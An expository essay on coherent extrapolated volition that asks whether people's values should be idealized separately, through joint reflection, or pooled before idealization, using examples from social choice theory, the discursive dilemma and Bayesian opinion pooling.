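# Idealizing people's values separately or together: the order of extrapolation and aggregation

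## The two steps and the three ways to order them

Several proposals for very powerful AI would have the system serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than just what they ask for today. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, though economists and moral philosophers worked with similar ideas well before that. Such a target involves two steps. Idealization, which writers on CEV usually call extrapolation, works out what someone would value with more knowledge, more thought and better self-understanding. Aggregation combines several people's values or judgments into one by a stated rule, such as averaging, voting or bargaining. Whoever specifies the target has to decide which step comes first and whether people do their improved thinking alone or together, and the decision can change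 the result.

### Idealization

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces idealization with an example. Fred faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does exactly what he asked but doesn't really help him. We can describe what went wrong in several ways: Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, he will predictably wish he had chosen the other one, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was. The last description also gives a method for idealization, which is to correct what Fred believes, keep what he cares about, and see what he chooses. Yudkowsky calls Fred's actual choice his decision, and the choice he would make if he knew the facts his volition.

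The economist John Harsanyi made the same distinction without AI in mind. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, when only medicine A would work. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences, though he concedes that these are theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe the way one observes a purchase. This matters for everything built on idealization, because an AI cannot look up Fred's volition and has to compute it by a procedure that somebody wrote.

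Missing facts are the easy case. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact Fred simply hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he felt less of it he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The extrapolated Fred knows himself better and lives up more fully to his own wish to be better, but he has learned nothing new about the outside world. Extrapolation is also harder when Fred can't yet understand the question. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what code an AI should run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible future Freds would write different code.

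People disagree about which changes count as improvements even for one person. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed to test a desire by confronting it repeatedly and vividly with relevant information, and to call it rational if it survived. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that a compulsive eater's desire would pass this test even though the eater knows the dangers. Harsanyi would probably exclude that desire. He sets aside compulsive behavior such as endless hand-washing as resting on "spurious" preferences, along with preferences that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable. So the same person, given the same facts, can end up with different idealized values under the two procedures. An entry on extrapolated volition at the forum LessWrong adds a filter on the inputs. It lets valid arguments change the person's mind but excludes anything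 that merely changes minds, such as a rotating spiral of pixels that in effect hacks the brain. A designer therefore has to choose among several idealization procedures.

### Aggregation

Idealizing Fred's values doesn't settle anything about Steve's. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, illustrates the step from one person to several. A friend asks for orange juice, not knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, so bringing it would not help them. Suppose instead that two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You look for a safe kind that both of them like. If there is none, you look for one that suits one of them and leaves the other lukewarm, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. Taking the poison into account is part of idealization, but the coin flip is part of aggregation, and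 no further knowledge about juice could replace it.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that CEV has the structure of what economists call social choice, which derives a group decision from individual views. He argues that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to find, because the result depends on standing (whose views count), measurement (how the designer finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because any process for making them must already include some people and weigh their views somehow. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where men voted on whether women could vote.

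The result depends on the choice of rule. A headcount gives every preference equal weight. Yudkowsky also wants strength and clarity to count, so a mild, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

A target meant to serve many people needs both idealization and aggregation. Aggregation alone preserves people's mistakes. Suppose five people must choose one box together, and all five wrongly believe that the diamond is in box A. Any voting rule that respects unanimity will choose box A, and none of them will get the diamond. Idealizing each person's wishes without aggregating them leaves the AI with a separate set for each person.

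Yudkowsky considers it quite unlikely, though he doesn't rule it out, that everyone would arrive at the same values if they thought for long enough. If they did, idealization would be enough and there would be no need to aggregate. According to Arbital, nearly all idealized humans might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings.

I don't think the AI could skip aggregation by granting each person their own idealized wish, so that Fred gets Fred's world and Steve gets Steve's. I agree with Yudkowsky that somebody must still specify who counts as an individual (infants? chimpanzees?) and what happens when one person's wish affects another's. Those are rules for combining people's wishes, and the programmers would have to get them right on the first try, since nobody could revise them afterwards.

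### Coherent extrapolated volition and its vocabulary

Under CEV, an advanced AI would act on what humankind's idealized wishes agree on. Yudkowsky describes these as our wishes if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and "had grown up farther together". He intended CEV as a starting point, not a permanent government. The AI would first work out what we want, which might be a quite different system. He uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between many people's idealized wishes, with no strong disagreement to counter it.

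He also names three things that can go wrong with an idealized wish. Spread is how much the possible results of idealizing the same person or group differ. If the best prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it and would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealized wish to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument first. At long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

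All three quantities reduce the weight the AI should give a wish, and they reduce it faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He calls the three quantities ad hoc, and later in the same paper he makes his rules about coherence and influence optional, so the quantities are better treated as a vocabulary than as a finished theory.

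Spread, which is variation among one person's possible idealized selves, is easily confused with disagreement between people. If half of Fred's possible idealized selves want to live in Detroit and half in Salt Lake City, there is spread, even if Fred is the only person on Earth. If all of Fred's idealized selves choose Detroit and all of Steve's choose Salt Lake City, the two men disagree, but neither has any spread. Aggregation deals with the disagreement but doesn't make Fred more predictable.

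### Three procedures

Write v1, ..., vn for the present values of n people. Let E be a procedure that takes one set of values and returns an idealized set. Let J be a procedure that takes all n sets at once and returns n idealized sets, one for each person, after everyone has reflected in contact with everyone else. Let A be the rule that takes n sets and returns one. There are then three ways to build the target:

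- Separate idealization is A(E(v1), ..., E(vn)). Each person's values go through E without influence from the others' reflection, and A combines the results.
- Joint reflection is A(J(v1, ..., vn)). People talk, argue and change one another while their values improve, and A combines whatever differences remain.
- Pooling first is E(A(v1, ..., vn)). A combines present values into one set, and E then idealizes that set.

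Where idealization has spread, each expression stands for a range of possible results and not for a single one.

In the example of the five people choosing one box, separate idealization means that the AI works out what each person would choose on learning where the diamond is, one person at a time, and then holds the vote. Under joint reflection, it works out what they would choose after learning this and talking it over, and then holds the vote. Pooling first is harder to picture. If the aggregation step A is a vote, it returns only "box A", and the extrapolation step E can't correct the mistake because the ballots don't mention the diamond. For E to correct it, A has to return a composite that wants the diamond and believes it is in box A. A voting rule that works well at the end of a procedure may therefore be useless at the beginning. E also has to be extended, because Yudkowsky and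 Harsanyi both define idealization for a person, who has beliefs to correct and regrets to anticipate. Pooling first requires a definition of what it would mean for a composite of five people to think for another week.

The phrase "aggregating before extrapolating" can mean either joint reflection or pooling first. A short forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues that it would be better to construct the coherent volition of humanity first "and only then to extrapolate it". Taken literally, this is pooling first, because a single volition is formed and then improved. But someone who hears that people should "come together" before the idealizing starts may well picture a very long conversation, which is joint reflection. One commenter on the post argued for the opposite order, expecting agreement to come more easily if human thought is extrapolated first. The commenter imagined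 people compromising and cooperating on shared goals, which they can do only if they are still separate people.

The important difference between joint reflection and pooling first is whether individual people remain during extrapolation. In joint reflection, Fred can hear Steve out and stay unconvinced, and A receives his dissent intact. Under pooling first, A weighs Fred's view against everyone else's before anybody has learned anything. Only the composite develops after that, so no individual is left to be persuaded or to object. Yudkowsky's notion of distance also becomes hard to apply, because it measures how difficult it would be to explain a wish to your present self, and a composite has no present self. One could perhaps measure the distance to each of the n real people instead, but that would be a new definition.

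### Information and influence

Under separate idealization, E can still give Fred facts about other people, such as what Steve wants, what Steve's life is like, and how much a given policy would hurt him. Learning such facts, which we can call information, may lead Fred to care about things he had never considered. Influence occurs when other people's reflection changes Fred's. For example, he might soften because Steve has softened, give way because everyone he respects holds the opposite view, or adopt an ideal that two other people invented while arguing. Separate idealization can allow information while excluding influence, whereas joint reflection allows both.

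Brandt wanted roughly this separation. His test relied on reflection about available information "without influence by prestige of someone", and it also barred evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings. Sennett considers this separation illegitimate. Brandt's evidence that facts can alter desires came from real psychotherapies, which also used many non-cognitive methods that he left out of his own procedure. It is fair to ask how much the facts would alter desires without those methods. It is also not obvious that influence should be excluded. Harsanyi remarks that people mostly benefit from their inclination to follow others' example and advice, though it sometimes misleads them.

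If E may tell Fred facts about other people, his result can depend on Steve's present values as well as his own, although the notation shows only v1. "Separate" can still mean that Fred's idealized values may depend on facts about the others as they are now, but not on how the others' reflection turns out.

Idealizing people separately is hard to combine with giving them all the facts, because the results of other people's reflection are also facts. In Arbital's version of CEV, people are to know everything the AI knows, and an AI that has idealized Steve knows what idealized Steve concluded. If it tells Fred, and tells Steve what idealized Fred concluded, the two men influence each other without talking, and separate idealization becomes a kind of joint reflection. A designer who wants to keep the procedures apart must therefore withhold some true information from the people whose values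 the AI is idealizing, which is in tension with the aim of finding out what they would want if they knew more.

Yudkowsky defines coherence in CEV as agreement between individual people's idealized wishes. This puts aggregation last and seems to rule out pooling first. Whether the step before aggregation is E or J depends on how much influence the words "had grown up farther together" allow.

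## What "grown up farther together" asks for

Yudkowsky explains the phrase in three short paragraphs. He says the AI should not work out the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People predictably interact with other people, so a model of their wishes has to try to model those interactions too. This excludes the strictest kind of separate idealization, in which Fred thinks alone for fifty years with a good library. It leaves open whether Fred and Steve must grow up in the same modelled world, or the AI can take Fred's wishes from one model and Steve's from another.

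### Why not a padded cell?

One of his reasons is that modelling interaction brings the extrapolation closer to reality. This argument is weak on its own, because idealization departs from reality on purpose. Nobody will ever know everything the AI knows, and a procedure that accepts so large a departure can hardly reject the padded cell just for being unrealistic. A better objection is that solitude changes people in ways unrelated to knowing more or thinking better. When a reader asked how the extrapolation works, Yudkowsky described inserting new knowledge into your mind, having you sit and think for a year, and seeing what your opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. Fifty years alone would probably make you a very strange person, and the AI would then mistake the effects of isolation for your wishes.

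Infants are the extreme case. An adult extrapolated alone still brings decades of other people's influence, but a baby brings almost none. Yudkowsky suspects that a six-month-old's purely individual volition would lack the social and moral complexity to want what adults would call rescue, and that following it might produce a kind of super-infant who never becomes human in the usual sense. He raises this as an objection to granting each individual their own wish, but it also applies to extrapolating each person's values separately. He doesn't consider the matter settled, and imagines a later civilization asking what would be so wrong with letting the infants go their own way.

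His other reason is that the extrapolation should include the social forces that make people nicer. He thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, citing how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus. Changes like that spread from person to person, and a model of isolated thinkers might miss them. But social forces also make people crueler. A model built for accuracy would include those forces too, while one built to find out what people would want at their best might leave them out, so the two reasons support slightly different models.

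### Who decides which influences count?

Yudkowsky lets the process leave out some influences. It need not search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show, and he adds later that social forces are included only "if we want them to be". It is less clear who "we" are. He writes that "our CEV" may judge some influences not worth extrapolating, but if CEV means the finished result, the result would have to determine its own inputs.

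He discusses the general form of this problem when answering a question about wisdom. You can't start by asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because you haven't yet defined "wiser". You can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the self who meets that definition the same question, and repeat until the answers stop changing. In the television example, a well-informed Fred asks the AI to leave out the trash-talk shows, the AI extrapolates him without them, and the new Fred reviews the list. The list may never stop changing, and two different first lists may lead to different final ones.

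A further difficulty, which Yudkowsky doesn't discuss, is that several people may want incompatible upbringings. In his scheme, the AI asks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it asks what Fred's volition wants. That works for Fred's hatred of Steve, which is Fred's own. But suppose Steve is a preacher who wants religious argument to count, and Fred wants to grow up without being preached at. If they grow up in one modelled world, at least one of them won't get the upbringing he asked for, whereas separate worlds could give both what they want.

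The programmers can't avoid the problem by picking the nice influences themselves. Yudkowsky considers a version of CEV that extrapolates compassion but not hatred, and objects that somebody must first have judged compassion to be better. He wants the process to extrapolate that human judgment along with everything else. He accepts that this could turn out badly. If only 20% of people cared about being nice, the other 80% might vote to exclude them from the next version of the process, or to make sure that they grew up selfish too, which he calls "a real possibility". He expects better because of an intuition that most people wish they were better people, though he calls this intuition worthless as reasoning.

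Arbital also rules out choosing by asking the AI what civilization will actually think a thousand years from now. The AI's own actions would affect the answer, and if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. So growing up together can't just mean whatever happens next, and somebody still has to say which changes are improvements.

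### Passages about individuals

Other passages in the 2004 paper treat people one at a time, including the definition of coherence as agreement between individual volitions. When a reader asked how the extrapolation works and suggested treating current and historical people as a data set and extending its trends, Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind. Asked whether people's wishes might fail to cohere, he listed four things that should reduce disagreement: more knowledge, better thinking, less weight on impulses that people would rather not have, and leaving out decisions they would not want included. Growing up together isn't on the list, which would be a surprising omission if he expected most of the agreement to come from people talking to one another. In his example, the wishes of people who hate one another cancel out, while those of Gandhi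 and Martin Luther King add up because each of them loves everyone, which doesn't depend on their having met.

A thought experiment about terrorists is more informative. Yudkowsky asks what advice al-Qaeda programmers would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. Yudkowsky thinks they would first advise extrapolating an Eliezer who knew more, thought faster, was more the person he wished he were, and "had grown up farther together with humanity". Still afraid that he carried too many of his old mistakes, they would then advise including the whole world in the extrapolation. So in this use of the phrase, growing up together with other people improves Eliezer's values, but their own wishes become part of the result only with the second piece of advice.

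The answer to the paper's last question sounds more collective. Asked how detailed the extrapolation must be, Yudkowsky replies that the AI is trying to extrapolate "a population volition, not the volition of any one individual". He adds that he pictures this as a detailed attempt to extrapolate individual minds and their social interaction, because that is what he wants the AI to approximate.

If people's wishes fail to cohere, Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second "order of evaluation" before giving up. He never says what the two orders are, and nothing connects this remark with combining people's present values before improving them. Elsewhere he uses the term for other things, such as settling which desires belong in a volition before asking what the volition wants, or keeping the AI's own effect on the future from making the calculation circular.

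### One history, many histories or a forecast

The passages allow at least three readings. In the most literal one, joint reflection, the AI models one shared history in which everybody learns, argues and changes. It then combines the wishes people have at the end of that history.

On another reading, the AI models a separate history for each person and merges the results last. Fred's history contains Steve, who can argue with Fred and change his mind, but the AI takes only Fred's wishes from it and gets Steve's from Steve's own history. A participant in an online discussion of CEV understood the 2004 paper this way. Each person's result would reflect their dealings with others, but the others' interests would count only as far as that person cared about them.

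Modeling one shared history can give a different result from modeling a separate history for each person. Suppose Fred wants to keep the town's old theater and Steve wants to demolish it. They argue for years. In half of the possible histories Fred persuades Steve, and in the other half Steve persuades Fred. If the AI models one shared history, they always end up agreeing, but if it models a history for each man independently, they agree only half the time. In a quarter of cases each man keeps his original view, even though one of them changes his mind in every history. In another quarter they swap views.

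Yudkowsky wants the AI to compute the whole spread of histories rather than rely on a single one, which removes some of the difference but not all of it. Taken separately, each man is equally likely to end up on either side. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence requires individual volitions that are "unspread" where they agree, so the men have no coherent wish about the theater. But an AI that kept the shared histories intact, instead of recording only each man's separate chances, would also learn that the two men would settle the question between themselves. In both cases Yudkowsky's advice would be to keep the options open by leaving the theater standing and to wait for the men's decision.

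If each person gets a separate history, the AI also has to decide what Steve is like in Fred's. If Steve stays as he is today, Fred spends fifty years growing up alongside a man who never learns anything, and they have hardly grown up "together". If Steve grows too, the AI has to model his growth, including Fred's effect on him. Fred's history is then a complete shared history, and the AI has to build one like it for every person on Earth, using each to learn only that person's wishes. By the definitions used so far, this is not separate idealization, because Fred's values depend on how Steve's reflection turns out. Only the version in which Steve never changes qualifies. The word "farther" favors a Steve who grows, and therefore some form of joint reflection, though perhaps one in which each person can choose which influences to accept.

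The remaining reading treats CEV as a statistical forecast about a population. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might predict humankind's wishes more reliably than any one person's. For example, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition, without knowing which people would. He has a practical reason to want this, since there may be a limit to how well the AI can predict individuals if it must avoid models so detailed that they are themselves conscious.

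Whether large numbers help depends on how much people influence one another. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of everyone else. In a group of about 2,700 people, the share who agree will then fall between 78% and 82% in 99 cases out of 100. But suppose people follow one another completely, so that everybody agrees in 80% of histories and nobody does in the rest. Each person's chance is still 80%, but the group's share is always 100% or zero, and adding more people doesn't make it easier to predict. Real influence would fall somewhere in between. The more growing up together changes people's minds in the same direction, the less the AI can count on individual surprises to cancel out.

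Forecasting is mostly a way of estimating what a detailed model of minds and their interaction would show, so it is compatible with either of the other readings. It doesn't pool first, because the AI never builds a composite out of present values. It is less ambitious, though. Yudkowsky guesses that the AI should look for measures that are good enough across the range of possible outcomes, as a kind of emergency first aid. He warns that such a measure may not match the best decision of any individual, or the best vote of any real adult humankind. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part in the extrapolation, but guesses that CEV could work without that.

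If the spread is too large even for that, he thinks CEV would fail as a solution and the AI should stop safely. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to the proposal, asks how stopping would prevent other people from creating superintelligent minds by other techniques. The objection matters for the choice of reading because insisting on modelling every influence accurately may make the process more likely to end with no answer.

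### Does one person have a single result?

The participant who wanted to merge individual results considered a case where two groups each build an AI that serves the idealized wishes of its own members, and the two AIs negotiate. Ideally, the outcome would be much like what one AI built for both groups would have done. The participant argued that an easy way to get this is to build every group's result by merging, "all the way from the bottom up".

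Merging alone doesn't guarantee that property. Three groups of three people might vote 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3 on a proposal, so two of the three groups support it but only four of the nine people do. Joint reflection makes the property harder to get, because two groups that grow up apart never hear each other's arguments, and negotiating afterwards may not make up for that.

Another participant replied that the argument took the "bottom" for granted. If Fred's values never changed with experience, every sound procedure would find the same idealized Fred, and merging could wait until each person's result was complete. But if experience does change them, procedures that give Fred different encounters will produce different Freds, and no fact settles which is the real one. To get a single result for Fred, the AI must already merge several Freds. It is then merging parts of people, and the process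 preserves "Fred's values" no better than it would preserve "New Jersey's values." The first participant accepted this, but added that parts of a person might need a different merging rule from whole people.

The reply applies directly to "grown up farther together", because other people are among the experiences that vary most. A designer who decides whom Fred meets, and in what order, partly decides which of his possible selves he becomes. These possible selves still differ from a group of separate people, because they all develop from the Fred who exists today, and he may have wishes about how he should develop. Someone in a later discussion described a person who values a feeling of heat in the mouth without realizing that it can come from either temperature or spice. On learning this, the person might value one, both or neither, and it seems right that they should choose. Fred and Steve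 have no common earlier self who could settle their disagreement about the theater in that way.

Present Fred may have no opinion on the matter, or his possible selves may each settle it differently. Even then, the AI doesn't have to reduce those selves to one. In an August 2008 comment, Yudkowsky applied the idea of coherence to one person as well, saying that an AI run on a single extrapolated human should act only on the parts that cohere and keep its options open elsewhere. The AI can therefore carry Fred's whole range of results into aggregation, but it would then need a rule for combining ranges, which an ordinary ballot with one choice per voter doesn't provide.

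### The later wording

Arbital's account of CEV doesn't mention growing up together. Its list of improvements otherwise follows the 2004 paper closely:

| 2004 paper | Arbital |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Knew everything the AI knew |
| Thought faster | Thought as fast as the AI and considered all the arguments |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Knew ourselves perfectly, with better self-control or ability to modify ourselves |
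| Had grown up farther together | No separate clause |

This is weak evidence that Yudkowsky changed his mind. Arbital introduces its list with "roughly", and the list also leaves out the 2004 phrases about extrapolating and interpreting our wishes as we would want. Where Arbital names knowledge, argument and self-knowledge as the three core directions of extrapolation, it considers them "on an individual level", so one would not expect a clause about groups in that passage. It still includes other people as a source of arguments. In one of its examples, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but somebody could talk you out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations.

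Much of the rest of the account does fit separate idealization better. Arbital describes Alice, Bob and Carol as each having an extrapolated volition. It discusses giving these volitions equal weight and using a parliament-like procedure in which a minority can concentrate its influence on the questions it cares about most. None of this requires Alice and Bob to have influenced each other first.

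So the omission matters in practice for a designer who works from Arbital's list alone. An AI could satisfy the list by giving Fred the facts, every valid argument, and enough self-knowledge while he sat in a padded cell. He might hear the full case against revenge, but he would not become fond of a Capulet or feel ashamed in front of one, and the list doesn't specify whether that should count.

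## When the order changes the answer

Under some rules, every procedure leads to the same target, so nobody needs to settle how much influence "grown up farther together" allows. Two steps commute when doing them in either order gives the same result. Adding 3 to a number commutes with adding 5, but not with doubling. If you start with 10, adding 3 first gives 26, while doubling first gives 23. Separate idealization and pooling first use the same two steps, E and A, in opposite orders, so they agree whenever E and A commute. Joint reflection replaces E with J, so it isn't a reordering of those steps.

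### Three views about animals

Suppose three people give animals' interests weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, where 0 means animals don't count and 1 means they count as much as humans. Suppose also that reflection moves each weight halfway to the nearer extreme, 0 or 1. Real reflection surely isn't this tidy, but the rule is somewhat plausible, since people who lean one way may find more arguments for that side when they think it over.

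Under separate idealization, the person at 0.9 moves to 0.95 and the two people at 0.4 move to 0.2, for an average of 0.45. Under pooling first, the average of the present views is about 0.57, which is nearer to 1 than to 0, so reflection raises it to about 0.78. Only the order differs between the two cases. The one strong view raises the initial average above the midpoint, so reflection moves the pooled view toward 1, even though it would move two of the three people toward 0.

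This example doesn't show which order a designer should prefer. Two of the three people would end up at 0.2, far from the 0.78 that pooling first gives, but nobody would end up at the 0.45 that separate idealization gives either. The example does show that pooling first can be very sensitive to small errors. If the first person's view were 0.69 instead of 0.9, the average would be just under one half and reflection would lower it to 0.25. At 0.71, the average would be just over one half and reflection would raise it to 0.75. Separate idealization gives about 0.42 in both cases.

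The two orders agree for every set of starting views if and only if the reflection rule is linear, meaning that everyone's new view is the same straight-line function of their old one. For example, if reflection moved everyone halfway to 1, the three people would end up at 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7, with an average of 0.78, and pooling first would also give 0.78. The original rule is linear on each side of the midpoint but jumps there, so the orders can disagree only when people start on different sides. With views of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, both orders give 0.85.

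For a smoothly curved rule, the gap depends on how much people disagree. Suppose reflection squares each view. Idealizing the original three people's views separately and then averaging gives 0.38, while pooling first gives 0.32. The difference is exactly the variance of their starting views, a measure of how spread out those views are.

Replacing the average with the median also makes both orders give the same answer here. The median of the present views is 0.4, which reflection lowers to 0.2, and the median of the separately idealized views is also 0.2. With an odd number of people, the median commutes with any rule that keeps people in the same order, because the person in the middle stays in the middle. But the median ignores how far away the others are, so the person at 0.9 could have started at 0.5 or at 1 without changing the result.

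The same problem arises without any simulated years of thought, because a simple threshold isn't linear either. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, discuss a content-moderation system that might give each option moral points and permit only options with a positive score. Suppose three people score leaving a photograph online at 5, −1 and −1. If the system averages the scores first, the result is 1 and it permits the option. If it applies the threshold to each person's score and then counts votes, the option loses by two to one.

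### Voting and deducing

Averages suit views that come in degrees. Yes-or-no judgments usually go to a majority vote, and there the order can matter even when idealization consists of one step of elementary logic. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the problem the discursive dilemma. Let p be "fish feel pain" and q be "it is wrong to cause pain for sport", and suppose everyone agrees that angling is wrong exactly if both are true. Three people judge as follows:

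| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent. If they vote on p and q and the AI deduces the conclusion from the outcome, the answer is that angling is wrong, but if each person draws the conclusion alone and they vote on that, the answer is that it isn't. Deduction is part of extrapolation, since it works out what people's other views commit them to, and voting is aggregation. Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in courts, where one majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract and a different majority may find a breach, even though only one judge in three thinks the defendant is liable.

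List and Pettit also give a case where the two orders differ as much as possible. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these claims and rejects the third, and no two reject the same one. Every claim therefore wins by two votes to one, so voting on the claims first and then deducing the decision commits the group to a sacrifice that all three employees reject.

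Even that result depends on which propositions are treated as the premises. A composite built from all the majority verdicts about angling would accept p and q but deny that both are true. E would have to repair the contradiction, and logic alone doesn't determine how. It could accept the conclusion, or keep the denial and give up p or q. List and Pettit point out that a group may reason in either direction, and that people often disagree about which propositions should have priority. A designer who pools first must therefore tell the AI which of the majority's judgments to reject.

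Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty in general. List and Pettit prove that no rule can always return a complete, consistent and logically closed set of judgments if it accepts any combination of individually rational views, treats people alike and treats propositions alike. The proof needs only two people and the propositions p, q, "p and q" and "not (p and q)".

The orders do agree for some groups. If the same majority accepts both p and q, voting and deducing give "yes" in either order. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, gives a more general condition, which he calls unidimensional alignment. It holds when you can line people up from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the middle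 person about everything, so its judgments are as consistent as that person's. This is the median again, and it works only because one line can describe all the disagreements. No such line exists for the angling table.

Another option is to require a supermajority. For three linked questions, the group avoids contradictions if it accepts only what more than two thirds of people accept. Suppose 70% accept p and 70% accept q. At least 40% must accept both, so at most 60% can deny the conjunction, which is too few for the group to deny it. The higher threshold resembles Yudkowsky's requirement of coherence. The results of the two orders can still differ, however. If only 40% accept both, the group accepts the conjunction when it votes first and deduces afterwards, but reaches no verdict when people deduce first and then vote. This is less alarming than opposite verdicts, but it could still lead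 an AI to act under one order and wait under the other.

### Beliefs and new evidence

Statisticians have studied the order problem longest in the case of beliefs. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) ask whether experts should combine their opinions before or after learning the outcome of an experiment. Suppose Fred gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and Steve gives it 0.1. Both then receive evidence they consider four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

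Each man updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, which multiplies his odds by 4. Fred's odds go from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of about 0.97. Steve's go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 0.31. The average of the updated beliefs is 0.64. If the AI averages first, it starts from 0.5, or odds of 1:1, and the evidence raises them to 4:1, or 0.80.

Geometric pooling gives 0.80 whether we pool before or after the evidence. For two people with equal weight and a claim that is either true or false, it multiplies their odds and takes the square root. If we pool before the evidence, 9 times 1/9 is 1, so the pooled odds are even, and the evidence raises them to 4 to 1. If we pool after the evidence, 36 times 4/9 is 16, and the square root is 4, so the pooled odds are again 4 to 1. The results match because the evidence multiplies each man's odds by 4, which multiplies their geometric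 average by 4.

A pooling rule that gives the same result in both orders is externally Bayesian, a term that Genest and his colleagues credit to Madansky's 1964 work. Madansky's *Externally Bayesian Groups* states this as the axiom that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling with weights that sum to one is the only formula with this property.

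His proof assumes a shared likelihood, meaning everyone agrees how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If Steve thought the evidence uninformative, he would stay at odds of 1 to 9, and the geometric pool of the updated beliefs would be odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. An AI that pooled first would have to decide how strong the evidence is before it could update the composite. It would reach 0.80 using Fred's estimate of that strength and 0.50 using Steve's. To reach 0.67, it would have to pool their opinions about the evidence as well as about the claim.

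It also matters who learns the evidence. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, separates public information, which every member learns, from private information, which only one member learns. Suppose only Fred sees the evidence. Geometric pooling with equal weights then gives 0.67, because Fred's opinion gets only half the weight, although a group that fully used what Fred knows would be at 0.80. Multiplying the two men's odds without taking a root gives the right answer, since 36 times 1/9 is 4, and odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.80. But if both men see the same evidence, that rule counts it twice and gives odds of 16 to 1. Dietrich proves that no pooling rule handles both kinds of information correctly when the evidence lies outside the set of events to which the group assigns probabilities. If that set includes the evidence, geometric pooling works for both kinds as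 long as every member has some weight.

#### Why anyone would still average

Geometric pooling has its own drawback, which is that the result can depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose the question is what a hooked fish feels. Fred gives 0.8 to sharp pain, 0.1 to dull pain and 0.1 to no pain, while Steve gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both are 90% sure that the fish feels some pain, but geometric pooling over the three possibilities makes the group only 85% sure. If the AI combines the two kinds of pain into one possibility before pooling, the result is 90%. Averaging gives 90% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports that no formula can both commute with updating and give the same result whether possibilities are combined before or after pooling, though it adds that some statisticians see no reason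 why a group's probabilities should behave like one person's.

The fish example also shows why a theorem in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) does not rule out geometric pooling. The theorem concerns rules under which a group prefers one option to another whenever all its experts do, and values an option more when every expert's estimate of it rises. With at least four possible states of the world, the only such rule that always commutes with updating is dictatorship, which adopts one fixed expert's beliefs. Geometric pooling breaks the first condition. Fred and Steve would both pay 88 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the fish feels pain, but their group would refuse because its pooled probability is 85%.

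Yang thinks the requirement that both orders give the same answer is often too strong. In his example, Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to no disease outbreak, 0.1 to a mild one and 0 to a severe one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob that it is severe, so averaging their updated beliefs gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2. Averaging first and then updating gives 1/11. Yang finds the lower figure reasonable because Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely and so has proved a poorer guide than Bob.

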